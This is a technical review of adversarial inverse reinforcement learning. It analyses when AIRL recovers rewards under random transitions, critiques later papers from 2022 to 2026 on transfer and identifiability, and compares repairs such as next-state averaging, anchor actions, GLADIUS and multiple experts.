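The true reward fits worse than a reward that is the same in both rooms. An exact fit would give an average loss of 2 log 2, or 1.386. The loss is higher than this by 0.010 for the true reward and value function, by 0.0055 for a flat reward and value function with the best constant score, and by 0.0035 for the minimiser. The minimiser's reward gap is wrong by 64%, yet its loss is only about 0.25% above that of an exact fit, so a low discriminator loss is poor evidence that AIRL has recovered the reward.

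A short calculation explains the figure of 0.356. Suppose g and h both have a gap of H between the rooms. The average squared error of the score is then

0.022(1 − H)² + 0.04H².

The first term measures how far the average score for each button falls from its target, and it is zero at the true gap, H = 1. The second comes from the randomness of individual presses and is zero at H = 0. Their sum is smallest at H = 0.022/0.062, or about 0.355, and the exact loss is smallest at 0.356.

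If the buttons work with probability p and the expert's preference is weak, the same calculation gives a gap of about (2p − 1)² times the true one. One factor of 2p − 1 appears because unreliable buttons weaken the expert's preference, and the other because the room reached is an unreliable sign of which button the expert pressed. An analyst who knows p can correct for the first, but AIRL corrects for neither. With γ = 0.5, buttons that work 99% of the time would give a gap of 0.96, so a little randomness does little harm in this example, but buttons that work 60% of the time would give a gap of 0.04.

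### Where training comes to rest

These figures assume that the learner keeps the expert's policy, but that policy is not a fixed point of AIRL training. A policy trained on a reward gap of 0.356 presses button 2 with probability 0.527, compared with the expert's 0.574.

Once the policies differ, the learner spends less time in B than the expert. The discriminator uses this difference to tell them apart, so it raises the score in B and lowers it in A. Training reaches equilibrium when the policy is soft-optimal for g and the discriminator minimises its loss on the expert's and learner's transitions, given the share of time each spends in each room. Solving these conditions numerically gives a reward gap of about 0.455 and a probability of 0.534 for button 2.

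So the learner recovers less than half the true reward gap and does not copy the expert correctly. An analyst could detect this by comparing how often the learner and the expert press each button. That comparison would not reveal a problem in the three-state process, because the learner's behaviour there matches the expert's exactly. If someone later repaired the buttons so that they always worked, an expert with the true reward would press button 2 with probability 0.622, and an agent with the learned reward would press it with probability 0.557.

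### Uneven shrinkage

With two rooms, the error changes only the scale of the reward, and B still ranks above A. With more states, the ranking can change because some states are easier to reach reliably than others.

In this example, rooms C, D and E have rewards of 0.85, 1 and 0, and γ is still 0.5. From any room, button 1 always leads to C. Button 2 leads to D with probability 0.8 and to E with probability 0.2, and button 3 swaps these two probabilities. The three buttons have linearly independent transition probabilities, so the expert's policy again determines the reward up to a constant.

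Only button 1 leads to C, so AIRL can fit those transitions exactly. The scores for D and E are compromises between buttons 2 and 3. When the policy is held at the expert's and g is shifted so that C has its true reward of 0.85, the discriminator gives D a reward of 0.71 and E 0.35. This ranks D, the best room, below C, the second-best. Allowing for the different state distributions at the resting point raises D only to about 0.75.

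If button 2 later always leads to D, an expert with the true reward will press it more often than button 1, while an agent trained on g will press button 1 more often.

### The 2017 test on random processes

The same reasoning bears on the small tabular test in the 2017 paper, whose transition matrices may have been either stochastic or deterministic.

If the transitions were random, the next state would carry very little information about the action under the same illustrative settings as before (rows of uniform random numbers, γ = 0.9 and an entropy weight of 1). The true reward for state 0 is 1 higher than for the other states, but the least-squares approximation used for the two rooms makes it only about 0.02 higher when the learner has the expert's policy, and about 0.03 higher at the resting point.

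A picture of such a reward would look almost uniform, unlike the match that Fu and colleagues show. With these settings, deterministic transitions would explain their result much more easily than random ones, but the settings they actually used are unknown.

### A model in which agents can buy luck

The trajectory formula that Fu and colleagues use to derive AIRL, and that Kim and colleagues criticised, is also flawed. It multiplies the transition probabilities by the exponential of the trajectory's total reward, which does not correctly describe a soft-optimal expert when transitions are random.

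Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential. A trajectory's weight is then the exponential of its reward plus the sum of log T(s'|s,a) over its steps. An unlikely outcome lowers the exponent by a fixed amount, which a large enough reward can offset. In effect, the model lets the agent choose the outcome it wants in exchange for a lower exponent, whereas a real agent can choose only its action.

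The RiskyPath example simplifies one from Brian Ziebart's doctoral thesis. An agent starts in s₀ and can take a safe route through s₁ to the goal s₂. It can also try a shortcut, which leads to s₂ half the time and to a bad state s₃ the other half. Reaching s₂ earns 1 and reaching s₃ earns −100, so the shortcut has an expected reward of −49.5.

Suppose the first step is undiscounted and γ = 0.2. The reward on the safe route comes one step later, so that route has weight e^0.2 = 1.22. The lucky short cut has weight ½e = 1.36, and the unlucky one has practically zero. According to the model, the agent takes the short cut 53% of the time and almost always gets lucky when it does. A soft-optimal agent would practically never take it. Making s₃ even worse would not change the model's prediction, because the unlucky trajectory already has almost no weight.

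The two rooms with 80% buttons show the same distortion. Without discounting, and away from the end of the trajectory, the formula implies that button 2 leads to B 92% of the time and button 1 leads there 40% of the time, while the true figures are 80% and 20%.

The distortion comes from how the model values an uncertain future. Ignoring discounting, adding up the weights of all the trajectories that can follow an action gives the action a value of

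r(s) + log E[exp V(s')],

where the soft Bellman equation has r(s) + E[V(s')]. The log of an average exponential is never less than the plain average, and it exceeds the average by more when the outcomes vary more. The model therefore gives a bonus to actions with uncertain results.

Ziebart's later maximum causal entropy model avoids this problem. Gleave and Toyer note that the entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows at the time. Maximising reward plus causal entropy gives the soft-optimal expert.

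### Which flaw causes the failure

According to Kang's summary, AIRL recovers the expert's advantage under deterministic transitions but not under random ones, because its trajectory model is "fundamentally myopic". Gleave and Toyer explain the problem differently. They hold that one can derive AIRL from the causal model, but that many of AIRL's key results still need deterministic transitions.

The word "myopic" comes from Cao and colleagues, who compare the trajectory formula with the behaviour of a soft-optimal agent and conclude that the formula tacitly assumes a policy proportional to exp f(s,a). If f is the reward, an agent with this policy considers only its immediate payoff. But they show that a version of the formula with a time-varying reward reproduces a soft-optimal expert exactly when f equals the advantage, up to a constant at each time. Each factor exp f is then proportional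 to the probability of the expert's action, and the formula gives the correct probability of every trajectory, even under random transitions.

In the two noisy rooms, a score that takes the action as an input reaches the exact optimum, f = log π_E(a|s), whatever model motivated the discriminator, but a score that depends only on the current and next states does not. The argument about the form of f, which Kang also makes, is therefore enough to explain why AIRL fails to reach the advantage, and the trajectory model cannot be the cause.

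The trajectory model does undermine the separate claim that training the discriminator makes the demonstrations more likely under the learned reward. That claim requires the learner's reweighted transitions to match the trajectory formula, which Fu and colleagues argue will happen once the policy reaches its optimum. When transitions are random, generally no policy can produce the formula's distribution, because no policy can make a button that works 80% of the time work 92% of the time.

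AIRL's policy step does not have this defect, because the learner maximises f plus entropy in the real environment, where it can choose its actions but not the outcomes of random transitions. The policy step therefore solves the causal problem even though its derivation starts from the other model, which supports Gleave and Toyer's view.

It also means that AIRL need not produce the reckless behaviour that RiskyPath might suggest. In the noisy rooms, the learner has a weaker preference between the buttons than the expert does. In *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the poor performance of earlier methods in stochastic environments partly to risk-seeking. They also object that a reward computed from one observed next state treats a random outcome as if it were fixed. They replace h(s')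 with its expected value, which addresses the second problem.

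## Later tests of transfer, 2022 to 2026

Most later tests of transfer used MuJoCo simulations, where the state and action determine the next state. The learned rewards often transferred badly there too, so random transitions cannot explain all of AIRL's failures. Researchers therefore looked for causes in the training procedure.

### Discriminators that forget

Fu and colleagues noticed in 2017 that a discriminator can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, argue that this makes a learned reward depend on the training policy as well as on the transition law. The final discriminator may then give the wrong rewards for a new agent's clumsy early behaviour.

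They tested the idea with GAIL on HalfCheetah. They saved the discriminator every five iterations, trained a separate policy on the true reward, and used each saved discriminator to score that policy's behaviour from every stage of its training. The early discriminators distinguished poor behaviour from the expert's well. The final ones did not, and gave poor behaviour higher rewards than good behaviour. They did not repeat the test with AIRL, but AIRL's discriminator also trains against a changing policy.

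DARL averages the rewards from all the saved discriminators, about 100 after 500 iterations. It also passes the state and action through separate encoders trained to keep as little information as possible about the next state. The aim is to keep shaping out of the reward without making the reward state-only.

To test transfer, Luo and colleagues drew 20 strengths of gravity between 5.3 and 18 (Earth's is 9.8) and picked one at random for each episode. They trained new policies on the learned rewards and counted how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether an update had improved the policy, which would happen about half the time by chance.

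| Task | AIRL, state-only g | AIRL, state-action g | GAIL | DARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Walker2d | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

State-only AIRL imitated the HalfCheetah expert well in the original environment, with a return of 4,245 against the expert's 3,930. But under changed gravity, its learned reward agreed with the true reward on only 29% of updates.

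These figures are weaker evidence about the recovery theorem. The experts were deterministic and therefore not soft-optimal. Luo and colleagues derived each baseline's reward from its final discriminator and do not say whether they kept g alone. They did not try an ensemble of AIRL discriminators, which would have shown how much forgetting contributed to AIRL's low scores.

The best weight on the information penalty for DARL's encoders varied widely, from 0.0003 for Hopper and Walker2d to 1 for Ant. When the test changed joint damping as well as gravity, DARL's Ant policy did much worse than a GAIL policy transferred without retraining.

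### A rank condition in place of decomposability

The most sustained defence of AIRL comes from a group at Shanghai University and its collaborators. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) accept that the proof of Theorem 5.1 needs repair and propose a condition they consider more intuitive than decomposability.

They start from the equation that the 2017 proof mishandled,

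δ(s) = Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s')|s,a] for every action a,

and average it over the expert's actions. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy, let I be the identity matrix and let n be the number of states. Their condition is

rank(P − I) = n − 1.

The rank of P − I is the number of its linearly independent rows. Each row of P sums to one, so P − I maps constant vectors to zero and its rank is always less than n. If the rank is n − 1, P − I maps only constant vectors to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, as γ approaches 1, Δ must be constant and AIRL must recover the reward up to a constant.

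The conclusion does not follow. In matrix form, the averaged equation is (I − γP)Δ = δ, where δ is unknown. Zhang and colleagues set δ to zero, which assumes that the learned reward already equals the true one. Without that assumption, the averaged equation does not constrain Δ, because any Δ satisfies it for some δ. The constraint on Δ came from requiring the same δ for every action, and averaging over actions removes that requirement.

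The condition holds in the two-state cycle where the agent has no choices, because P − I has rank 1, but any reward fits the agent's behaviour. It also holds in the three-state process with the safe and risky actions. There, the expert moves from every state to y half the time and to x and z a quarter of the time each, so P − I has rank 2. The true reward and its negative still produce the same behaviour.

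Zhang and colleagues give an example meant to show the opposite failure, a decomposable process from which AIRL cannot recover the reward. The agent can never leave state 1 or state 3, and from state 2 it moves to each of the three states with probability 1/3. The rank is 1 when it should be 2. But whether the reward is recoverable depends on what the actions do. If state 2 has three actions that each lead to a different state with certainty, the 2017 theorem applies and the expert's policy determines the reward up to a constant. If all the actions in state 2 have the same random outcome, the policy gives no information about the reward. Both processes have the same matrix P, so no condition on P alone can distinguish them.

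The rank condition measures whether the expert's long-run behaviour depends on where it starts. The rank is n − 1 exactly when there is a single group of states that the expert, once inside, never leaves and keeps revisiting. This property is neither necessary nor sufficient for recovering the reward, though it is reasonable to want it in training data.

Even a correct uniqueness condition would not ensure that AIRL's discriminator can represent the optimal discriminator, which Kang lists as a separate requirement. The two rooms with 80% buttons meet both the rank and completeness conditions, but AIRL still recovers less than half of the true reward gap there.

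### The random-matrix argument

An analyst usually does not know P and so cannot check its rank. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this hardly matters, because the rank condition almost always holds when there are many states.

They treat P as random and, with no other information, assume that every possible row of probabilities is equally likely. They then study the singular values of P − I, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank. They prove that one singular value is zero and that, with high probability, all the others lie within a distance of order n^(−1/4) of 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states matched this result. The condition therefore holds by a wide margin, and they conclude that AIRL's design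 does not cause the poor transfer.

With 900 states, a typical entry of such a matrix is about 1/900, so wherever the agent is, it could be almost anywhere one step later. Few environments behave like this. In a 30-by-30 grid, which also has 900 states, an agent that moves to adjacent cells can reach at most four cells in one step, so every row of P contains at least 896 zeros. If the agent picks its four directions equally often and stays put when it hits a wall, the smallest nonzero singular value of P − I is 0.0027, far below 1.

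Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to matrices with known obstacles, but only if the obstacles affect few rows. In their maze simulations, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers grew wider. They leave richer prior information to future work.

Their conclusion about uniqueness is nearly right for the matrices they do study, though for a different reason. Independently drawn matrices for two or more actions almost certainly satisfy the completeness condition. But AIRL's discriminator does worst in these environments. With 900 states and four actions, the least-squares approximation used for the noisy rooms suggests that AIRL would recover roughly a thousandth of the true reward differences.

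The random-matrix paper also assumes that the expert always takes the single best action, which undermines its starting equation. It supposes that two rewards with the same best actions have the same gaps between Q-values. In the original two rooms with γ = 0.9, such an expert behaves identically whether room B's reward is 1 or 1,000 higher than room A's, but the gap between the two buttons' Q-values is 0.9 in the first case and 900 in the second.

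### PPO for training, SAC for transfer

Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL's design is not at fault and blame the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy. They compare proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from behaviour that the current policy has just produced, with soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC also reuses old behaviour, so it needs less data, and it adds an entropy bonus with weight α.

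The two papers give different reasons for avoiding SAC while AIRL is learning the reward. The first derives an extra term, γαE[log π(a'|s')], in the reward that SAC-trained AIRL recovers. This term depends on the old transition law, so it would hurt transfer. But the derivation includes entropy in the learner's Bellman equation and not in the expert's. If the expert is soft-optimal with the same α, the term appears on both sides and cancels.

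AIRL's reward for the policy, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus with weight 1. SAC adds another, so entropy is counted twice and the learner no longer settles on the expert's policy. In the two rooms with reliable buttons and γ = 0.9, where the true reward gap is 1, training converges to a gap of 1.09 if SAC's entropy weight α is 0.2, and 1.31 if α is 1. PPO without an entropy bonus avoids this problem.

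The second paper's explanation is variance. It says that algorithms that reuse old data must weight each sample by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old policy's, and that these weights make the updates unstable. This is true of some algorithms, but SAC as usually implemented does not use such ratios.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Zhang and colleagues trained AIRL with either PPO or SAC, then trained a new policy on each learned reward with either algorithm, giving four combinations. They ran five transfers with five random seeds each. Two repeated the 2017 tests, which used a maze with a moved wall and an ant with disabled legs. The other three used mazes with more walls and an ant with legs twice as long.

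PPO in training followed by SAC in the new environment did well in all five transfers, performing almost as well as a policy that SAC had trained on the true reward. PPO in both places did well in the simplest maze but worse elsewhere. Both combinations with SAC in training did poorly. The results were similar when Zhang and colleagues took the reward from six different points late in training.

The comparison between PPO and SAC in the new environment isolates the effect of the optimiser, because both use the same learned reward. It suggests that part of the ant's shortfall in 2017 came from weak optimisation rather than an error in the reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that several earlier studies, which used SAC in training or PPO in the new environment, judged AIRL unfairly.

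AIRL also imitated the expert better with SAC than with PPO. On four MuJoCo tasks, it learned faster and came close to the expert's return. Yet the reward learned with SAC transferred less well, which seems to conflict with the same paper's claim that a good policy cannot come from a bad reward.

The optimiser does not explain the AIRL failures that Luo and colleagues reported, however. They used PPO throughout, and the policies they trained on the true reward and on DARL's reward learned well in the same changed environments.

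The successes also do not show that g matched the true reward. The algorithm that both papers print passes the discriminator's full log-odds, including the shaping term, to the new environment. Under deterministic transitions, f can transfer as well as g, so a high return does not show whether AIRL separated the two. None of the five transfer tests compared the learned reward with the true one or addressed random transitions.

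### When episodes end early

The handling of episode endings is another source of error in many of these comparisons. AIRL never learns a reward for the absorbing state that ends an episode, and many implementations in effect set that reward to zero. The undetermined constant in g is harmless when episodes have a fixed length, but when the agent can end the episode, the constant determines whether doing so is attractive.

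Suppose a robot's true reward is 1 for each step that it starts upright and 0 after it falls, with γ = 0.99. Standing forever has a discounted return of 100, and falling on the first step has a return of 1. A learned reward that is 2 lower everywhere is correct up to a constant. It is −1 for each upright step and should be −2 for each step after a fall. Standing then returns −100 and falling returns −199, so standing is still better by 99. If the software instead gives 0 after the fall, falling returns −1 and the robot does best to fall immediately.

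The score f has a related bias. At the exact optimum, it equals the log-probability of the action under the expert's policy, which is never positive when the set of actions is finite. If a user trains a new agent on f without an entropy bonus and gives no reward after the episode ends, each extra step lowers the agent's total reward, regardless of the expert's goal.

Other methods have the opposite bias. DARL's reward is an average of −log(1 − D), which is always positive, so it rewards an agent for keeping the episode going. The standard versions of Hopper, Walker2d and Ant end the episode when the robot falls, and their true rewards also favour staying up. This probably made DARL look better in the comparison with AIRL, whose rewards can have either sign. It cannot explain DARL's whole advantage, because HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length and DARL scored 0.92 there too.

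### Poker without a next state

Some users have given up the state-only reward for practical reasons. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026; first posted in November 2025) applied AIRL to heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, using demonstrations from a database of online games.

Computing the structured score g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) requires the next state. A record of past games contains the state that followed the player's actual move, but not the state that would have followed another move, such as raising instead of calling. Poker also hides the opponent's cards. Silue and colleagues therefore used a single function f(s,a), which doesn't require the next state but recovers at best the expert's advantage. Even with the next state, the theorem would not have applied, because the deal makes transitions random.

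Plain AIRL did badly even as a source of useful rewards. Silue and colleagues trained a poker agent on AIRL's reward and played it against an agent trained on the game's own payoffs. The AIRL agent lost 0.693 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger compulsory bet). Folding every hand would lose about 0.75, because players alternate between posting half a big blind and a whole one.

Hybrid-AIRL adds a loss that pushes the policy directly towards the expert's actions. It also adds random noise to the policy's actions so that the discriminator is still trained on poor ones. When the true rewards of the demonstrations are available, it can also fit f to them, but the poker experiment did not use this option. The agent trained on its reward won 0.096 big blinds per hand against the same opponent. Silue and colleagues state that their method does not recover disentangled rewards.

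### Language models and process control

Recent work on language models also uses adversarial rewards without claiming to recover a true reward. AIRL-S, by Jin and colleagues, scores reasoning steps with the discriminator's log-odds. Its demonstrations can be solutions generated by the model being trained, filtered to those with correct final answers. In that case there is no outside expert whose reward the method could recover.

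Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) move further from the 2017 design in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, R-AIRL, uses an ordinary token classifier, with no policy probability in the formula and no split into g and h. The positive examples include the model's own answers when they match the expert's final answer, and the negative examples include expert solutions with errors deliberately added. The classifier therefore learns something closer to correctness than to authorship.

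They judge the reward by how useful it is. Training on it beat supervised training on the expert's solutions in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. For one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 85.8% with the reward and 70.1% with supervised training. Using the reward to choose among 16 sampled answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. The reward also located the faulty step in a solution with up to 86.1% accuracy.

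Answers vary in length, so a constant in the reward could favour long or short ones. Fanconi and colleagues guard against this by averaging the reward over the tokens, while Jin and colleagues rate a whole solution by its worst step. Both groups also report that their rewards transfer to other models, tasks or search methods. The transition law stays the same in these applications, so they do not need the kind of transfer the recovery theorem guarantees.

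Other applied papers still repeat the theorem's claim, often without its conditions. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on the control of industrial processes, states that AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state. It states this without mentioning deterministic transitions or decomposability, and the learned reward in its discriminator depends on the control input as well as the state.

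## Proposed repairs and what each one fixes

AIRL fails under random transitions for two separate reasons, so a repair must meet two requirements. First, the discriminator's score must be able to equal the expert's soft advantage A*. Changing the form of the score can make this possible. Second, the expert's behaviour must be consistent with only one reward, up to a constant. This usually requires extra information, such as the known reward of one action or the behaviour of a second expert.

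### Averaging over the next state

Zhan and colleagues learn a model T̂ of the transition probabilities and use it to average over the possible next states. Their score is

f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[φ(s')|s,a] − φ(s),

where φ plays the role of AIRL's h and the expectation uses T̂. The rest of the discriminator stays the same. The score no longer depends on which next state happened to occur, and neither does the advantage.

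If the reward term depends only on the state, this change fixes the example of the two rooms whose buttons work 80% of the time. To fit the expert exactly, φ and the reward term must now each be 1 higher in B than in A. The true reward gap is also 1, whereas the original AIRL score gave 0.455.

Zhan and colleagues, however, let the reward term depend on the action. R(s,a) can then equal A* with φ = 0, so the transition model adds nothing to what the discriminator can represent. In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) make the related criticism that the method is equivalent to behavioural cloning, because it maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions without enforcing the Bellman equation.

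An action-dependent R also leaves the shaping ambiguity in place. Zhan and colleagues prove a policy-invariance theorem, which states that R and f have the same soft-optimal policy for any function φ. The shaping term is therefore harmless in the training environment, but the expert's behaviour cannot determine φ.

They state the theorem for all transition laws, but it holds only if the expectation in f uses the law actually in force. Suppose the law changes and the user recomputes the expectation. At the exact optimum of the original training, the new score is

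log π_E(a|s) + γ(E_new[φ(s')|s,a] − E_old[φ(s')|s,a]).

An agent trained on this score repeats the expert's old action probabilities if φ = 0, and behaves as the expert would under the new transition law if φ = V*. Training does not favor either choice of φ.

A state-only reward term removes this freedom only if the transition law is complete, as Kang points out in the lecture note. In the three-state process with a safe and a risky action, the original AIRL score wrongly forced g to be the same in every state. With the repaired, averaged score, every multiple of (−1, 0, 1) fits exactly, including the true reward and its opposite. Which one training returns depends on details such as the network's initial weights.

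### Errors in the transition model

The averaged score is only as good as the transition model. Zhan and colleagues bound the effect of model error as follows. If the total variation distance between T and T̂ is at most ε, then for every reward that explains the expert under T, some reward explains the expert under T̂ and differs from it by at most

γ/(1 − γ) × |S| × ε × R_max,

where |S| is the number of states and R_max is the largest possible reward. They derive a similar bound on the difference in value between the optimal policies.

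The bound compares two sets of possible rewards and does not limit the error of the reward that training finds. In the noisy rooms, suppose the buttons are 70% reliable in the model but 80% reliable in reality. One reward that fits this model is the true reward plus 0.05 for pressing button 2 and minus 0.05 for pressing button 1, so a nearly correct reward exists. But a state-only reward fits only if its gap between the rooms is 1.5, when the true gap is 1. If the reliability in the model were 90%, the gap would be 0.75.

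The factor |S| makes the bound infinite for a robot simulator with continuous states. The same argument works with 2 in place of |S|, because total variation distance already sums the errors over all next states.

### Tests on noisy robots and Atari games

Zhan and colleagues tested their method on MuJoCo tasks with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, which the agent could not observe. These are the best returns they report on the three harder tasks:

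| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | AIRL | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 10 | 3109.4 | 1170.5 | 2509.0 |
| Walker2d | 100 | 3295.4 | 1740.7 | 3311.0 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 3268.9 | 3051.3 | 3497.8 |
| Hopper | 10 | 1786.0 | 2092.2 | 2408.4 |
| Hopper | 100 | 1489.6 | 2789.9 | 2820.9 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1516.0 | 2744.3 | 2858.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 1567.4 | 463.9 | 888.6 |
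| HalfCheetah | 100 | 1120.5 | 556.0 | 1108.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 1113.5 | 708.7 | 1162.8 |

Their method outperformed AIRL in every row with a tenth of the environment steps (1 million against 10 million). The advantage was largest on Walker2d and HalfCheetah with few demonstrations. On Hopper with 100 demonstrations, the two methods were about equal, and both earned almost twice the expert's return. A learner that matched the expert's policy would earn about the same return as the expert, so these scores do not measure how well either method explained the demonstrations.

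The comparison does not show that the averaged score caused the improvement. AIRL trained its policy with PPO, while the new method used SAC, reused old data and added short simulated trajectories from the transition model. Zhan and colleagues ran neither AIRL with SAC nor their own method with the observed φ(s') in place of its average.

The noiseless tests are a partial control. Without noise, the average over next states is the value at the one possible next state, so an accurate model gives the same shaping term as AIRL. Any difference in return must come from something other than the averaging. With 1,000 demonstrations and no noise, the new method's return was 2.01 times AIRL's on HalfCheetah, 1.21 times on Walker2d and 1.04 times on Hopper. With noise, the ratios were 1.64, 1.15 and 1.04. If averaging were the main reason for the improvement, the ratios should have been clearly higher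 with noise.

AIRL also failed on one noiseless task, where random transitions could not be the cause. On the inverted double pendulum, where the agent balances two linked poles on a cart, AIRL scored 355.3 and the expert scored 9356.7. GAIL scored 9324.4 with the same optimiser (PPO) and the same number of steps, so PPO alone cannot explain the failure either.

In the Atari tests, the agent sees only the screen, and the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. Zhan and colleagues replaced their transition model with a recurrent network suited to images and used 10 demonstrations from a trained agent. On Space Invaders their method scored 323.0, against 148.0 for a version of AIRL adapted to images and 445.5 for the expert. On BattleZone it scored 14,400, against 1,200 for the adapted AIRL and 22,300 for the expert. They tested only these two games because they had limited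 computing resources.

Three ablation studies give more detail:

- On Hopper with 1,000 demonstrations, they removed the simulated trajectories but kept the averaged score. The return was 2694.5, slightly below AIRL's 2744.3, though AIRL had used ten times as many steps. DAC, an off-policy relative of GAIL that also uses SAC, scored 2007.1.
- On noisy HalfCheetah, they varied the size of the transition model while training the policy only on real data. Larger models predicted better and led to higher returns, with most of the gain at the small end. This shows that a poor model does harm, but a run with φ fixed at zero would be needed to show that a good one helps.
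- On the single inverted pendulum, they raised the noise from 0.5 to 0.7. Their method's return fell from 1000.0 to 472.7 and the expert's from 1000.0 to 270.7. They did not run AIRL in this test.

These experiments all measured return in the training environment. None compared the learned reward with the true one or trained a new agent under changed transitions, so they provide no direct evidence about reward recovery.

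### An action whose reward is known

Magnac and Thesmar's approach from econometrics makes the reward unique. The analyst picks one "anchor" action a₀ in each state, which may differ between states, and supplies its reward r(s,a₀). The expert's policy and the transition law then determine every other reward, even when transitions are random and rewards depend on the action. Kang gives the proof in three steps. In John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, at a known cost.

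First, the expert's log-probabilities give every Q-value relative to the anchor's, so only the anchor's own Q-value is missing.

Second, there are two expressions for that missing value. The soft-optimal policy gives Q*(s,a₀) = V*(s) + log π*(a₀|s), and the Bellman equation gives Q*(s,a₀) = r(s,a₀) + γE[V*(s')|s,a₀]. Setting them equal leaves an equation in which only V* is unknown:

V*(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π*(a₀|s) + γE[V*(s')|s,a₀].

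The equation has exactly one solution, for the same reason that the soft Bellman equations do. The solution is the value of always taking the anchor action, with a bonus that is larger in states where the expert rarely chooses that action.

Third, putting V* in place of v in the reward formula of Cao and colleagues gives the reward of every action.

In the noisy rooms, button 1 is the anchor, with a known reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. The expert presses it with probability 0.426, so the bonus is 0.854 in both rooms. The equation for V* gives 1.909 in A and 2.909 in B, and the third step then recovers the correct rewards for button 2, which are 0 in A and 1 in B.

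Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because any expert policy is compatible with any choice of anchor rewards. But the choice still affects how an agent with the learned reward behaves when the environment changes. If the analyst sets the reward of button 1 to 0 in both rooms, the same calculation gives button 2 a reward of 0.3 in both rooms, which fits the expert perfectly. If someone then swaps the two buttons' functions, the expert will switch to pressing button 1 with probability 0.574, while an agent with the learned reward will still press button 2 with probability 0.574.

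A wrong anchor doesn't affect predictions if only the rewards change. Suppose someone pays the expert an extra 0.2 for each press of button 1 without changing what the buttons do. The true reward and the wrongly anchored one both give a probability of 0.525 that the expert will press button 2, because they still differ only by potential shaping under the old transition law. Kang and colleagues say that rewards known only up to shaping make counterfactual analysis impossible. That is right for changes to the transitions but too strong for changes to the rewards alone.

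### Estimating the reward from a fixed log

The three steps use the transition law, which is hard to estimate when the state has many variables. Kang and colleagues therefore designed GLADIUS, an estimator that needs neither a transition model nor new interaction with the environment. It fits a function Q(s,a), typically a neural network, to a fixed log of states, actions and next states.

One part of its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the policy that Q implies, which fixes the gaps between actions in each state. The other is the squared Bellman error at the anchor action, where the reward is known:

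(r(s,a₀) + γE[V_Q(s')|s,a₀] − Q(s,a₀))²,

where V_Q(s) is the log of the summed exponentials of Q(s,a). This part fixes the remaining level in each state. With unlimited data, only Q* minimises the sum of the two parts, at least over the states the expert visits.

The difficulty is the expectation inside the square. Using the one observed next state in its place causes double-sampling bias, which adds γ²Var(V_Q(s')) to the loss. Kang and colleagues remove this bias by training a second function, ζ(s,a), to predict V_Q(s') from the state and action. The average squared error of the best prediction is exactly the variance, so they subtract γ² times that error:

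(r(s,a₀) + γV_Q(s') − Q(s,a₀))² − γ²(V_Q(s') − ζ(s,a₀))².

The algorithm alternates between improving ζ and improving Q. At the end, ζ(s,a) estimates the expected value of the next state, so the reward is Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a). When transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and fitting Q does not require ζ. The same kind of regression could supply the average that Zhan and colleagues compute from a full transition model.

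Kang and colleagues prove that the error in Q shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2) with N observations and T^(−1/4) with T training steps. The proof assumes that the class of functions contains Q* and that its outputs at the observed data points respond sufficiently independently to the parameters. They show that very wide neural networks meet the second assumption under standard conditions. They report that GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing methods in simulations of Rust's bus problem, including a version with a very large state space.

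Avoiding a transition model is less of an advantage for predicting behaviour under new transitions. Kang and colleagues note that a user can study a change in rewards by running offline reinforcement learning on the old log, but needs a model of the new transition law to study a change in transitions.

### A second expert

The missing information can also come from another expert with the same reward but a different discount factor or transition law. In the two rooms with reliable buttons and γ = 0.5, an expert who likes room B behaves exactly like one who gets 0.5 for pressing button 2. Raising γ to 0.9 would tell them apart, because the first expert's probability of pressing button 2 would rise from 0.622 to 0.71 while the second's would not change. Swapping the buttons would also tell them apart.

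Cao and colleagues proved that two discount factors or two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, even if it depends on the action. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned their condition into one that a computer can check. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of that expert's unknown value function. Since the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

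log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')|s,a] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')|s,a].

With n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward changes both value functions without changing either policy, so one degree of freedom always remains. The reward is therefore recoverable up to a constant if and only if the coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1.

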